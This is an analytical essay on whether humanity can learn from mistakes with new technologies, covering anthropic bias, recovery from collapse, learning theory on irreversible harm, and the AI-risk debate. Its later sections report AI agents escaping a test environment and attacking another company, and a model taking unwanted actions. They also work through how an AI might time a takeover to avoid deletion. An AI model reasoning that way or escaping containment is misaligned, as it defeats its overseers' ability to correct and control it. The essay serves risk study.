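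*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. Because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, the paper concludes that this chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, it concludes that the chance is probably below 1 in 870,000.

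These limits do not apply to dangers people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. By the rule of three, that record alone cannot rule out a nearly 4 percent yearly chance that a nuclear war will end civilization.

Researchers also disagree about whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence at all. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore understates the risk. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of every 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 45 have an eruption that kills everyone, and 5 have an eruption that people survive. Only 5 of the 55 worlds with survivors, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in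 their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. Ćirković and colleagues say that historical estimates deserve no confidence for disasters that would certainly kill everyone.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, look for evidence that avoids this problem. If cosmic disasters often sterilized planets, most intelligent species would appear early in the history of the universe, before a disaster reached them. They calculate, from when habitable planets form and humanity's relatively late appearance, that such disasters strike a given habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

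Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that no correction is necessary. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. The world might be dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, or safer, with a 1 in 11 chance. The chance of surviving the one eruption is 10 percent in both worlds, so the fact that people survived doesn't help distinguish them. The remaining calculation is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips, and it favours the safer world by about 72 to 1.

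In Thomas's view, the factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors of a dangerous world would see, but it leaves out how rare those survivors are. People have a 55 percent chance of surviving each period in the dangerous world and a 92 percent chance in the safer one. Their survival is therefore evidence that they live in the safer world, and this exactly offsets the bias in the record. Thomas adds that a Martian watching Earth, whose existence never depended on the eruptions, would draw the same conclusion from the same record.

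Thomas has the better argument, because it uses all the evidence, including the fact of survival. The argument rests on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own existence, as Thomas acknowledges. But the dispute makes little difference for a new technology, because even if survival counts as evidence, a few decades of it exclude only fairly large risks.

### What counts as recovery

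Almost by definition, people cannot learn from an unrecoverable disaster. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. They say that learning from failure is impossible "by definition" in the existential case. This leaves open which real disasters would be unrecoverable.

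Whether an unrecoverable harm ends trial and error also depends on what people can't recover. Trial and error could continue in some of Bostrom's existential catastrophes, such as a permanent halt in technology somewhat above today's level. Extinction clearly ends it. If civilization collapsed and people never rebuilt it, survivors could learn to hunt or farm better, but they could not correct how they had used the technology that ruined them.

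People could also survive in comfort and still lose the power to change course. Bostrom mentions a global regime that makes its overthrow impossible through constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain, and Grey and Segerie mention AI systems that permanently disempower humanity. Even if nobody died in such a disaster and everyone knew exactly which decision caused it, nobody would be able to correct the error.

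Permanence is hard to establish in these cases. Bostrom notes that the longer stagnation lasts, the more likely something is to break it. A regime that fell after 500 years would have been unrecoverable for the generations who lived and died under it, but not for humanity.

### Would civilization recover from a collapse?

There is more evidence about physical collapse. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked in 2020 whether a disaster that destroyed the world's food, water, power and government systems would lead to human extinction within a generation. Rodriguez thinks this is fairly unlikely even if 99.99 percent of people died, which would leave about 800,000 survivors. Leftover supplies might keep them alive for one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish. As few as 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, could repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez thinks extinction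 becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Much of this optimism depends on the survivors living in separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, the chance is 45 percent. If the same drought, disease or enemy reaches every group, their fates are linked, and the chance could be as high as 99 percent in either case. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the danger when the groups' fates are linked.

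Survivors would then have to rebuild. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, published later, Rodriguez considers a society that has fallen back to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several places once the climate became stable after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain's industrial revolution depended on a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture of innovation.

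A collapsed society would have less easily accessible fuel than eighteenth-century Britain had, but it would have books, tools and broken machines to learn from. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and the pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000. The main threat in the calculation is a natural disaster that kills everyone before then. Assuming a 1 in 870,000 chance of such a disaster each year, Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

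These percentages are more precise than the evidence allows. From the same two-million-year record, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a more cautious limit of 1 in 140,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of extinction during a 33,000-year wait would be about 21 percent. Survivors might also face lasting dangers that their distant ancestors did not. Rodriguez later became more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Rodriguez also warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong.

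Grey and Segerie, citing Rodriguez's work, describe irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely unlikely. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller goes further and argues that humans lack the power to annihilate themselves and are strong enough to recover from their errors. Past recoveries cannot establish this, because no disaster has yet brought down industrial civilization everywhere at once.

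Bostrom also expects that people would eventually rebuild after a global collapse, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why people would not recover. For example, the collapse might destroy a resource that recovery depends on. Or people might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization and be unable to erase that knowledge, so rebuilding the technology would also bring back the danger.

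Even if civilization recovers, the lesson might be lost. If rebuilding takes 3,000 years, the people who finish it will know about the original error only through whatever records survive. Bostrom thinks a cycle of collapse and recovery is unlikely to go on indefinitely, partly because later civilizations would try to learn from the failures of earlier ones. To do that, they would need to work out what caused the collapse before they built the same technology again.

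## What learning theory proves about mistakes that cannot be undone

Learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what learners can and cannot achieve, makes the argument about unrecoverable harm precise. Much of the theory concerns a simple problem in which a learner chooses repeatedly. Researchers can add heavy tails, very large losses or ruin to this problem one at a time and work out which of them makes learning impossible.

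### Bandits and regret

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each choice brings a random reward, and losses count as negative rewards. The learner doesn't know any arm's average reward and can learn about it only by choosing that arm. A hospital comparing two treatments, for example, must give each to enough patients to learn which is better, so some patients get the worse one.

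Regret measures the cost of learning. If the best arm has a mean reward of μ* and the arm used in round t has a mean of μₜ, the expected regret over T rounds is:

regret = E[(μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)]

Suppose one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and another cures 50 percent. Each patient who gets the worse treatment adds 0.1 to the regret. A hospital that alternated between the two treatments forever would have a regret of 50 after 1,000 patients and 50,000 after a million. Learning succeeds if regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. When rewards are bounded, regret can grow as slowly as log T for any particular set of arms (the options being compared), and like √T if the arms are as hard as possible to tell apart.

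Many bandit algorithms are optimistic. They add a margin for uncertainty to each arm's estimated mean and choose the arm with the highest total, so they try anything that might turn out to be good. This works because a learner can make up for early mistakes later.

Larger losses alone do not change the result. If every reward and loss were a million times larger, the regret would be too, but the average regret per round would still fall towards zero at the same rate. A learner who can keep playing after a catastrophic loss still learns from it, though what it learns may not make up for the loss if few rounds remain.

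### Heavy tails with a finite mean

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, proved that learners can also handle many heavy-tailed rewards. If the variance is finite, regret grows at the same rate as it does with bounded rewards. If the variance is infinite, their result requires the reward X to have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, meaning that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1. A power law meets this condition when its tail exponent α is above 1 + ε.

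Regret can then still grow like log T, but detecting small differences between arms adds much more regret. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best adds regret roughly proportional to (1/Δ)^(1/ε) × log T. The table shows the first factor for Δ = 0.1, in units where the moment is at most 1.

| Order of the finite moment (1 + ε) | (1/Δ)^(1/ε) at Δ = 0.1 | Worst-case growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (finite variance) | 10 | T^0.50 |
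| 1.5 | 100 | T^0.67 |
| 1.25 | 10,000 | T^0.80 |
| 1.1 | 10 billion | T^0.91 |

Bubeck and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors. In the last row, the average regret per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/11) in the worst case, which is the same rate at which an average loss converges to its true mean when α = 1.1.

To achieve these rates, a learner needs a better estimate of the mean than the ordinary average, which a single enormous value can distort. One alternative is the truncated mean, which counts any value beyond a threshold as zero. The threshold rises as data accumulate, so the estimate eventually leaves out very little.

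Another estimator is the median-of-means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Suppose nine accidents cost, in millions of dollars, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 600, in that order. The ordinary average is about $68 million. Three blocks of three have averages of $2 million, $2 million and $201 million, so the median-of-means is $2 million.

An answer of $2 million may look wrong to someone worried about disasters, since the $600 million accident could be the most informative of the nine. The method becomes accurate only when the blocks are long enough for a typical block to contain its share of large losses, which takes a very long record when α is near 1. It keeps one freak loss from misleading the learner, but it can't correct for disasters that haven't happened yet.

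These methods also require the learner to know something about the tail in advance, such as ε and an upper limit on the moment, which nobody is likely to know for a new technology. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) shows that if the variance is finite but its size is unknown, a learner whose regret must grow at the same rate on easy and hard problems can do no better than T^(2/3). After a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. If the rewards have a bounded range, the learner can achieve √T without knowing the range. So a cap on losses speeds up learning even when its size is unknown, though regret also grows in proportion to the cap.

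When ε is unknown too, the algorithm still has sublinear regret for every fixed ε above zero. But no algorithm can guarantee a single sublinear rate for all such ε, because learning becomes arbitrarily slow as ε approaches zero.

*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) identifies when a learner does not need this knowledge of the tail. Suppose an arm's rarest outcomes have a combined probability of 1 in 100, and its other outcomes have a standard deviation of $10 million. After about 100 trials, the rare outcomes may well not have occurred, and the statistical error in the average of the others is about $1 million. The learner can match the usual rates if the best arm's rare outcomes add no more to its mean than a fixed multiple of that error. The learner still needs to know the multiple and the range of probabilities it covers. Without that knowledge, no strategy achieves logarithmic regret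 in every such case, though some come arbitrarily close.

One example resembles a technology that usually works well but occasionally does great damage. The learner chooses between a safe arm, which always returns 0, and a risky arm, which returns about 0.5 nine times out of ten but has rare losses large enough to bring its true mean down to −Δ. These losses have about the heaviest tail that still allows a finite mean. When Δ is small, even a good algorithm has a regret that grows like (1/Δ) × e^(0.27/Δ) × log T. The exponential factor is about 230 at Δ = 0.05, 53,000 at Δ = 0.025 and more than 600 billion at Δ = 0.01. The learner could therefore keep using the harmful arm for an extremely long time, though it would eventually discover the harm if it could still play.

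### When the expected loss is infinite

When α is 1 or less, an uncapped loss has no finite mean, so the usual definition of regret does not work. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes one workaround, a learner that takes the median of each block of data and averages the medians. Its regret is sublinear even when random noise in the rewards has no mean.

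But they assume the noise is symmetric, so huge gains are as likely as huge losses, and they evaluate each arm by the centre of its distribution. Accident losses are lopsided. In the earlier Pareto example with α = 0.5, the median loss was only $4 million under every cap. A learner that evaluated a technology by its median loss would ignore the accidents that cause nearly all of the harm.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can abstain from acting. In each round, it sees a new case and either abstains or commits, which means following a policy that works well in familiar cases. If it abstains, its reward is 0 and it doesn't find out what committing would have done. If it commits, its reward is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. They measure how unfamiliar a case is by its distance from the most familiar one, where committing is known to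 be worthwhile. They also assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar cases have similar rewards.

Their first theorem concerns a learner that always commits in the first round. Suppose the distance of a new case has an infinite mean, and committing pays 1 − L × distance. The expected regret from the first round alone is then at least:

L × E[distance] − 1 = ∞

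The learner cannot reduce this later. The theorem also covers learners that commit at first with some fixed probability, or that wait a fixed number of rounds and then explore without checking how unfamiliar the case is. Standard bandit algorithms fail for this reason, because they begin by trying every arm.

The infinite loss is an average over everything that could happen in the first round, and the actual loss is often small. If L = 1 and the chance that the distance exceeds x is 1/x, half of all first attempts lose no more than 1. The learner can also keep playing after any of these losses, so the theorem shows that blind exploration has an unacceptable expected loss, not that the learner cannot recover.

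The theorem also depends on the mean being infinite. Liaw and Plaut note that exploring without regard to risk remains valid as long as every action has a bounded expected reward, even if the rewards are heavy-tailed. A cap on losses would therefore make the mean finite, although it could still be enormous.

A cautious learner can succeed even without a cap. Liaw and Plaut design one that abstains on any case outside a trusted region around the familiar cases. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until doing so proves harmful. The radius of the region grows like ln T, and regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of cases, including heavy-tailed ones.

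This caution can make the learner abstain often. If the chance that a case lies beyond distance r is 1/r, a learner with a million rounds abstains in about 7 percent of them, and one with a trillion rounds still abstains in about 3.6 percent. Learning is also slow when each case has many features. With ten features, the main part of the regret bound grows like T^(11/12), ignoring logarithmic factors that make it larger still.

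The paper's second theorem shows when caution stops helping. Suppose there are T rounds and every case is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might always give a reward of 1 or always give 1 − LT, and the learner can find out which only by committing. If T = 1,000, L = 1 and the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected regret is at least 499.5 for committing even once and 500 for never committing. Both figures grow linearly with T, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

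In the bad case, one mistake loses the learner about as much as it could gain in all 1,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut call such an error irreparable, but they acknowledge that this is true only for a fixed number of rounds. The loss is catastrophic over 1,000 rounds, but the learner can keep playing after it, and over a million rounds a loss of 999 would hardly matter.

### When losses end the game

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, add ruin to a bandit problem in which every reward lies between −1 and 1, so there are no heavy tails or large losses. The learner starts with a budget B, which corresponds to recovery capacity. The budget rises or falls with each reward, and play stops permanently when it runs out. One of their examples is a drug trial that an ethics committee will stop if the patients do too badly.

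Provably, no policy can guarantee sublinear regret in a bandit problem where play ends once the learner's budget runs out. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner who tries the wrong arm first falls 2 behind and then switches. With a budget of 1, the same mistake ends play, and the learner loses every later reward. With a budget of 2, the learner would survive the mistake and could switch, so trial and error would work in this example.

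When rewards are random, no fixed budget rules out ruin. Suppose an arm adds 1 to the budget with a 60 percent chance and subtracts 1 otherwise. A learner that starts with budget B and always uses this arm is eventually ruined with probability (0.4/0.6)^B, which is 30 percent for a budget of 3 and 1.7 percent for a budget of 10. A learner that must also discover which arm is best faces a higher risk of ruin. Each extra percentage point of risk reduces expected future rewards by about 1 percent, and that loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

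The arm with the best average may also be the wrong one to start with:

| Arm | Chance of +1 | Chance of −1 | Mean reward | Chance of eventual ruin with a budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Volatile | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 12.5% |

A learner with a small budget should use the steady arm until it has built up reserves, before looking for the arm with the highest mean. Riou and colleagues design a policy that does roughly this and prove, for rewards of −1, 0 or 1, that no other policy can do better on some problems without doing worse on others. Ordinary bandit algorithms explore mostly early, when losses are most likely to exhaust a small budget.

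### Asking for help

A larger budget cannot protect a learner from a single choice with permanent consequences. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice like one between two closed doors. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner has tried neither and cannot tell them apart. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, guessing has an expected regret of about T/2 over T rounds. A learner can escape this problem if mistakes are recoverable, if it knows enough beforehand, or if it can ask someone.

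In an earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues analyse how much a learner can achieve by asking for help when its only goal is to avoid irreparable harm. In each round the learner either acts on its own or consults a mentor, who shows what they would do in that case. The learner tries to maximize its chance of avoiding such harm in every round, which is again the product of its chances of avoiding it in each one.

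Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, whereas ordinary learning requires only the average regret per round to do so. To see why this matters, suppose a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing irreparable harm. Its error rate is only 0.1 percent, which would be excellent in an ordinary problem, but its chance of surviving all 1,000 mistakes is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

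They first prove that access to a mentor is not enough to prevent irreparable harm. Any learner that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero will, in some situations, almost certainly cause such harm, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with one safe action and one risky one. Advice about one section doesn't help the learner identify the safe action in any other.

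Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the learner asks for help 1,000 times. At least 90 percent of the sections then contain no advice, and in those the learner guesses wrong about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding irreparable harm is roughly 1 in 77,000.

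Nearby cases in this example carry similar risks, so similarity between cases is not enough to protect the learner either. The mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn from examples. A surgeon who operates on every tumour above a certain size has a learnable policy, because each answer helps narrow down the size. A policy that changes unpredictably across thousands of sections cannot be learned this way. The formal condition limits how many arbitrary patterns the possible policies can produce.

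Plaut and colleagues prove that learning succeeds when there is a mentor, a learnable policy and similarity between cases. Their algorithm usually follows a standard learning method but asks the mentor for help when a case is too far from the relevant cases it has already asked about. As the number of rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero, though that share can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds require about 100,000 questions if each case has one feature, and about 720,000 if it has ten.

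A learner could avoid irreparable harm and still achieve very little. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to learners that must also earn high rewards while their actions permanently change their surroundings. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same position. Some earlier definitions compared a learner only with the best it could still do after its past errors. By that standard, a learner that had gone through the wrong door would count as a success, because no later choice could make a difference.

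### How far this applies to societies

The impossibility theorems show that no method works in every situation their assumptions allow, which does not mean that a society facing irreparable risks must fail. Their proofs rely on situations designed to give the learner as little information as possible, such as a choice between two identical doors. Real decisions can offer more to go on. In 1945, for example, physicists could calculate whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The positive theorems offer limited reassurance, because they describe what happens over a very large number of rounds, and a society may make only a few decisions about its most dangerous technologies.

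Similar caution applies to the mentor. An individual AI system can have a mentor who already knows how to do the job safely, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon or a backup driver in a robotic vehicle. When a whole society adopts a new technology, nobody has lived with it before. Scientists and regulators can give useful advice, but they are predicting what will be safe and may be wrong. Regret measures only the gap between the learner and the mentor, so a society that perfectly followed mistaken experts would have zero regret even if it was ruined.

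A country that adopts the technology early could act as a mentor for others, but only if its mistakes do not harm them too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor is almost always safe. Liaw and Plaut warn that as the number of AI systems grows, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor to act as its mentor.

Abstaining is also harder for competing companies or countries than in the model, where it always yields 0. Suppose releasing an AI system has a 99 percent chance of earning a company 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing it 200. The expected result is −1.01, so a company that loses nothing by abstaining should abstain. But if abstaining would let rivals take customers worth 2, the company does better by releasing the system, even though the chance of losing 200 is the same.

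One company's restraint may not protect anyone if its rivals go ahead. If ten companies each have a 90 percent chance of abstaining from a dangerous release, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain is about 35 percent. A rule that bound all of them would bring their situation closer to the model. The model is too pessimistic about abstaining in one respect, because it assumes that a learner discovers nothing while it waits. A developer that delays a release can test and study the system in the meantime.

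The results also depend on new cases resembling old ones. This assumption fails if a small change can cause a large jump in harm, as in Perrier's model of an AI system that passes a critical point. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description of the cases could solve part of this problem. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots wider than 3 millimetres on an X-ray, a good description would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. But describing the cases that way requires knowing about the jump, and with a new AI system there may be nobody who does. Their algorithm also assumes that the learner can always recognize an unfamiliar case, which AI researchers do not yet know how to guarantee.

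The theorems cannot establish whether new AI systems fail in the same ways as earlier ones, which is an empirical question. They also leave out learning from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, one of the main ways people learn about danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who survives serious food poisoning and is more careful about food afterwards. The learner in their model cannot learn this way because it gets information only by asking the mentor.

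## Whether small AI failures teach enough to prevent unrecoverable ones

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that people cannot learn from an error that ends their ability to act. The disagreement is over whether smaller, earlier errors would teach people enough to prevent it. Supporters of trial and error expect AI systems to fail in many minor ways first, and people to make later systems safer as a result. Their opponents expect some of those lessons to stop applying once an AI system can take control from people, which is also when a mistake could become unrecoverable.

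### The cost of allowing no errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a classic defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted it with "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm. Nobody can show this for something untried, so the policy blocks new safety measures along with new dangers and leaves in place old hazards that an innovation might have removed.

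The harm from delay is easy to miss. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives each year and kill 100 people through side effects. If regulators hold it back for five years to study the side effects, 4,500 more people die than if they had approved it at once. Doctors could have traced the 500 deaths from side effects to the drug, but the families of the 5,000 people it could have saved may never learn that it would have helped.

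Wildavsky distinguishes anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Anticipation works well when people know what is coming and what to do about it. When they don't, they may spend heavily on preventing the wrong danger and have less left to deal with the one that occurs. Under great uncertainty, Wildavsky therefore prefers to build up resources that help against almost any danger, such as wealth and knowledge.

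Wildavsky describes trial and error as accepting small dangers in order to avoid large ones. He discusses the philosopher Robert Goodin's objection that the method suits only technologies whose errors would be small, which Goodin thought ruled out nuclear power. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports experimenting with AI only if the early errors are small and people can use them to make a very large one less likely.

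The policy analyst Adam Thierer has applied Wildavsky's ideas to digital technology and AI. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment by default, while courts, regulators and industry standards deal with harms as they appear. In a 2023 paper on existential risk and AI, he adds that worldwide control of advanced AI would be dangerous, because enforcing it might take mass surveillance or military force. If so, such control could also cause unrecoverable harm, since people might never be able to remove a regime with that much power.

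### Slow adoption as a safeguard

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more specific reason to expect small errors first. They described AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. It may transform society, but they expected this to take decades, because organizations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to show the cars were safe on a small scale before collecting data on a larger one. Regulators can also respond to a failure before people rely more heavily on a technology. After a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, in which automated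 trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic halts in trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still argue that human and organizational change will set the pace, but they now expect more upheaval. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change". They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to rely only on making models behave as intended or on restricting access to them.

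They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They think current systems are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

Narayanan points out that the argument from slow human institutions could fail in a fully closed loop, where AI systems develop their successors without people. As long as people handle the steps between automated tasks, they slow the process down and have chances to oversee it. Closing the loop could remove those chances. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than how much computing power a developer uses.

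The argument from slow adoption also does not cover harm done before adoption. An AI system that escapes from its developer's test environment can do harm before any hospital or bank has decided whether to use it, and this happened several times in 2026. These cases count against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, when organizations put systems to use, and not from development.

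### The attempt that has to work the first time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument against relying on early failures. They divide the development of AI into a period before any system could defeat humanity and a period after. People can survive their mistakes in the first period, so they do all their testing then. But their safety methods also have to work the first time they are needed in the second period. Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" in a 2022 essay.

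Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it for repairs after launch, and some probes fail because conditions in space differ from those in the tests. Engineers design a probe's parts, so they understand it much better than AI developers understand their models. Developers train a model on data and then have to investigate what the training produced.

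The argument does not require that people learn nothing from weak systems. It requires only that some lessons fail to carry over and that nobody knows beforehand which ones. Suppose there is a probability q that the lessons carry over to the first system able to take control. Let a be the risk of an unrecoverable failure if they do, and b the risk if they don't:

total risk = q × a + (1 − q) × b

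More testing on weak systems mainly reduces the risk of unrecoverable failure if the lessons carry over to advanced systems. If there is a 90 percent chance that they carry over, and a 50 percent risk of failure if they don't, cutting the risk when they do from 10 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the total risk from 14 percent to about 5 percent. Getting the total below 5 percent would take better reasons to believe that the lessons carry over, or a way to limit the damage if they don't.

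One reason to doubt that lessons from small failures carry over to unrecoverable ones is that a weak system has fewer options. If a bank clerk has never had the keys to the vault, the bank has little evidence of what the clerk would do with them. Similarly, a system that could not have taken control may behave well for years without showing what it would do if it could. In the theorems on asking for help, the learner relied on new cases resembling old ones, but here the new case differs in the most important respect, which is that the system can take control.

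The argument is weaker if the boundary between the two periods is gradual. A system with a small chance of taking control might try and fail, which would give people an unmistakable warning. Whether it would try depends partly on how soon its developer is likely to replace it. Suppose a system with goals of its own has a 10 percent chance of success now, would have a 90 percent chance in a year, and expects its developer to delete it if it fails. If the chance of being replaced within the year is 50 percent, waiting gives it a 45 percent chance of success, so it would do better to wait, and people would get no warning. If the chance of replacement is 95 percent, waiting gives it only a 4.5 percent chance of success, so it would do better to act at once and would probably fail.

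Even if the first system able to take control turned out to be safe, each later one, including those built by rivals, would be another critical attempt. Ten such systems, each with an independent 5 percent risk, would carry a total risk of about 40 percent. The later risks might be smaller, however, if people could use the first safe system to help control the others.

### What weaker systems can teach

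Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people must succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from failures before it. Researchers can produce small versions of the failures they fear, try out remedies, and check how well they understand what happens inside a model. Christiano thinks this makes the scientific problem much more like ordinary research than Yudkowsky suggests.

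He thinks the need to succeed the first time causes more trouble for institutions. Nothing forces a company to solve a problem that has not yet caused serious harm, and researchers may disagree about which experiments resemble the real danger. A company could therefore go ahead without solving the problem.

Christiano is right that weak systems can teach a great deal, but failed experiments are more informative than successful ones. Developers have little reason to trust a method with a stronger system if it can't control a weak one, but even if it can, they still need a reason to think it will keep working on stronger systems.

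By November 2026, Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as he said in a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but the harm would be unrecoverable even if nobody did.

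In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from that month, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, developers would build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year. These figures are one expert's judgement, since there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate them.

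The warning is compatible with Christiano's earlier reply, because early failures can teach useful lessons but not enough of them in time. He told Patel that fixing the ways models cheat in training will help for the next few generations, but he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. At the same lectures, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said one reason is that a system that has learned to produce answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

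Christiano also thinks that warning signs have already appeared. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that recent events are roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". He is concerned about whether people can respond. In another lecture, he described a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him as saying that people may already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough". He wants developers to stop training larger and smarter models until they have better ways to slow down later.

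Although their forecasts differ, Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect people to learn from weaker systems, and all worry about AI research that runs without human involvement. They disagree mainly about how soon that could happen and whether human institutions would slow it down.

### Errors that OpenAI survived and corrected

The earliest of several rounds of trial and error at OpenAI in 2026 involved a model that could work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better. It also added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it.

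OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. These results show that the safeguards worked on known failures of that model, but not that they would catch new kinds of failure in a more capable one.

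OpenAI published this account on July 20. On the same day, it discovered that a large group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and was attacking the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI stopped the agents and paused part of its training for two weeks. In August, it announced stronger barriers around test environments and much wider monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

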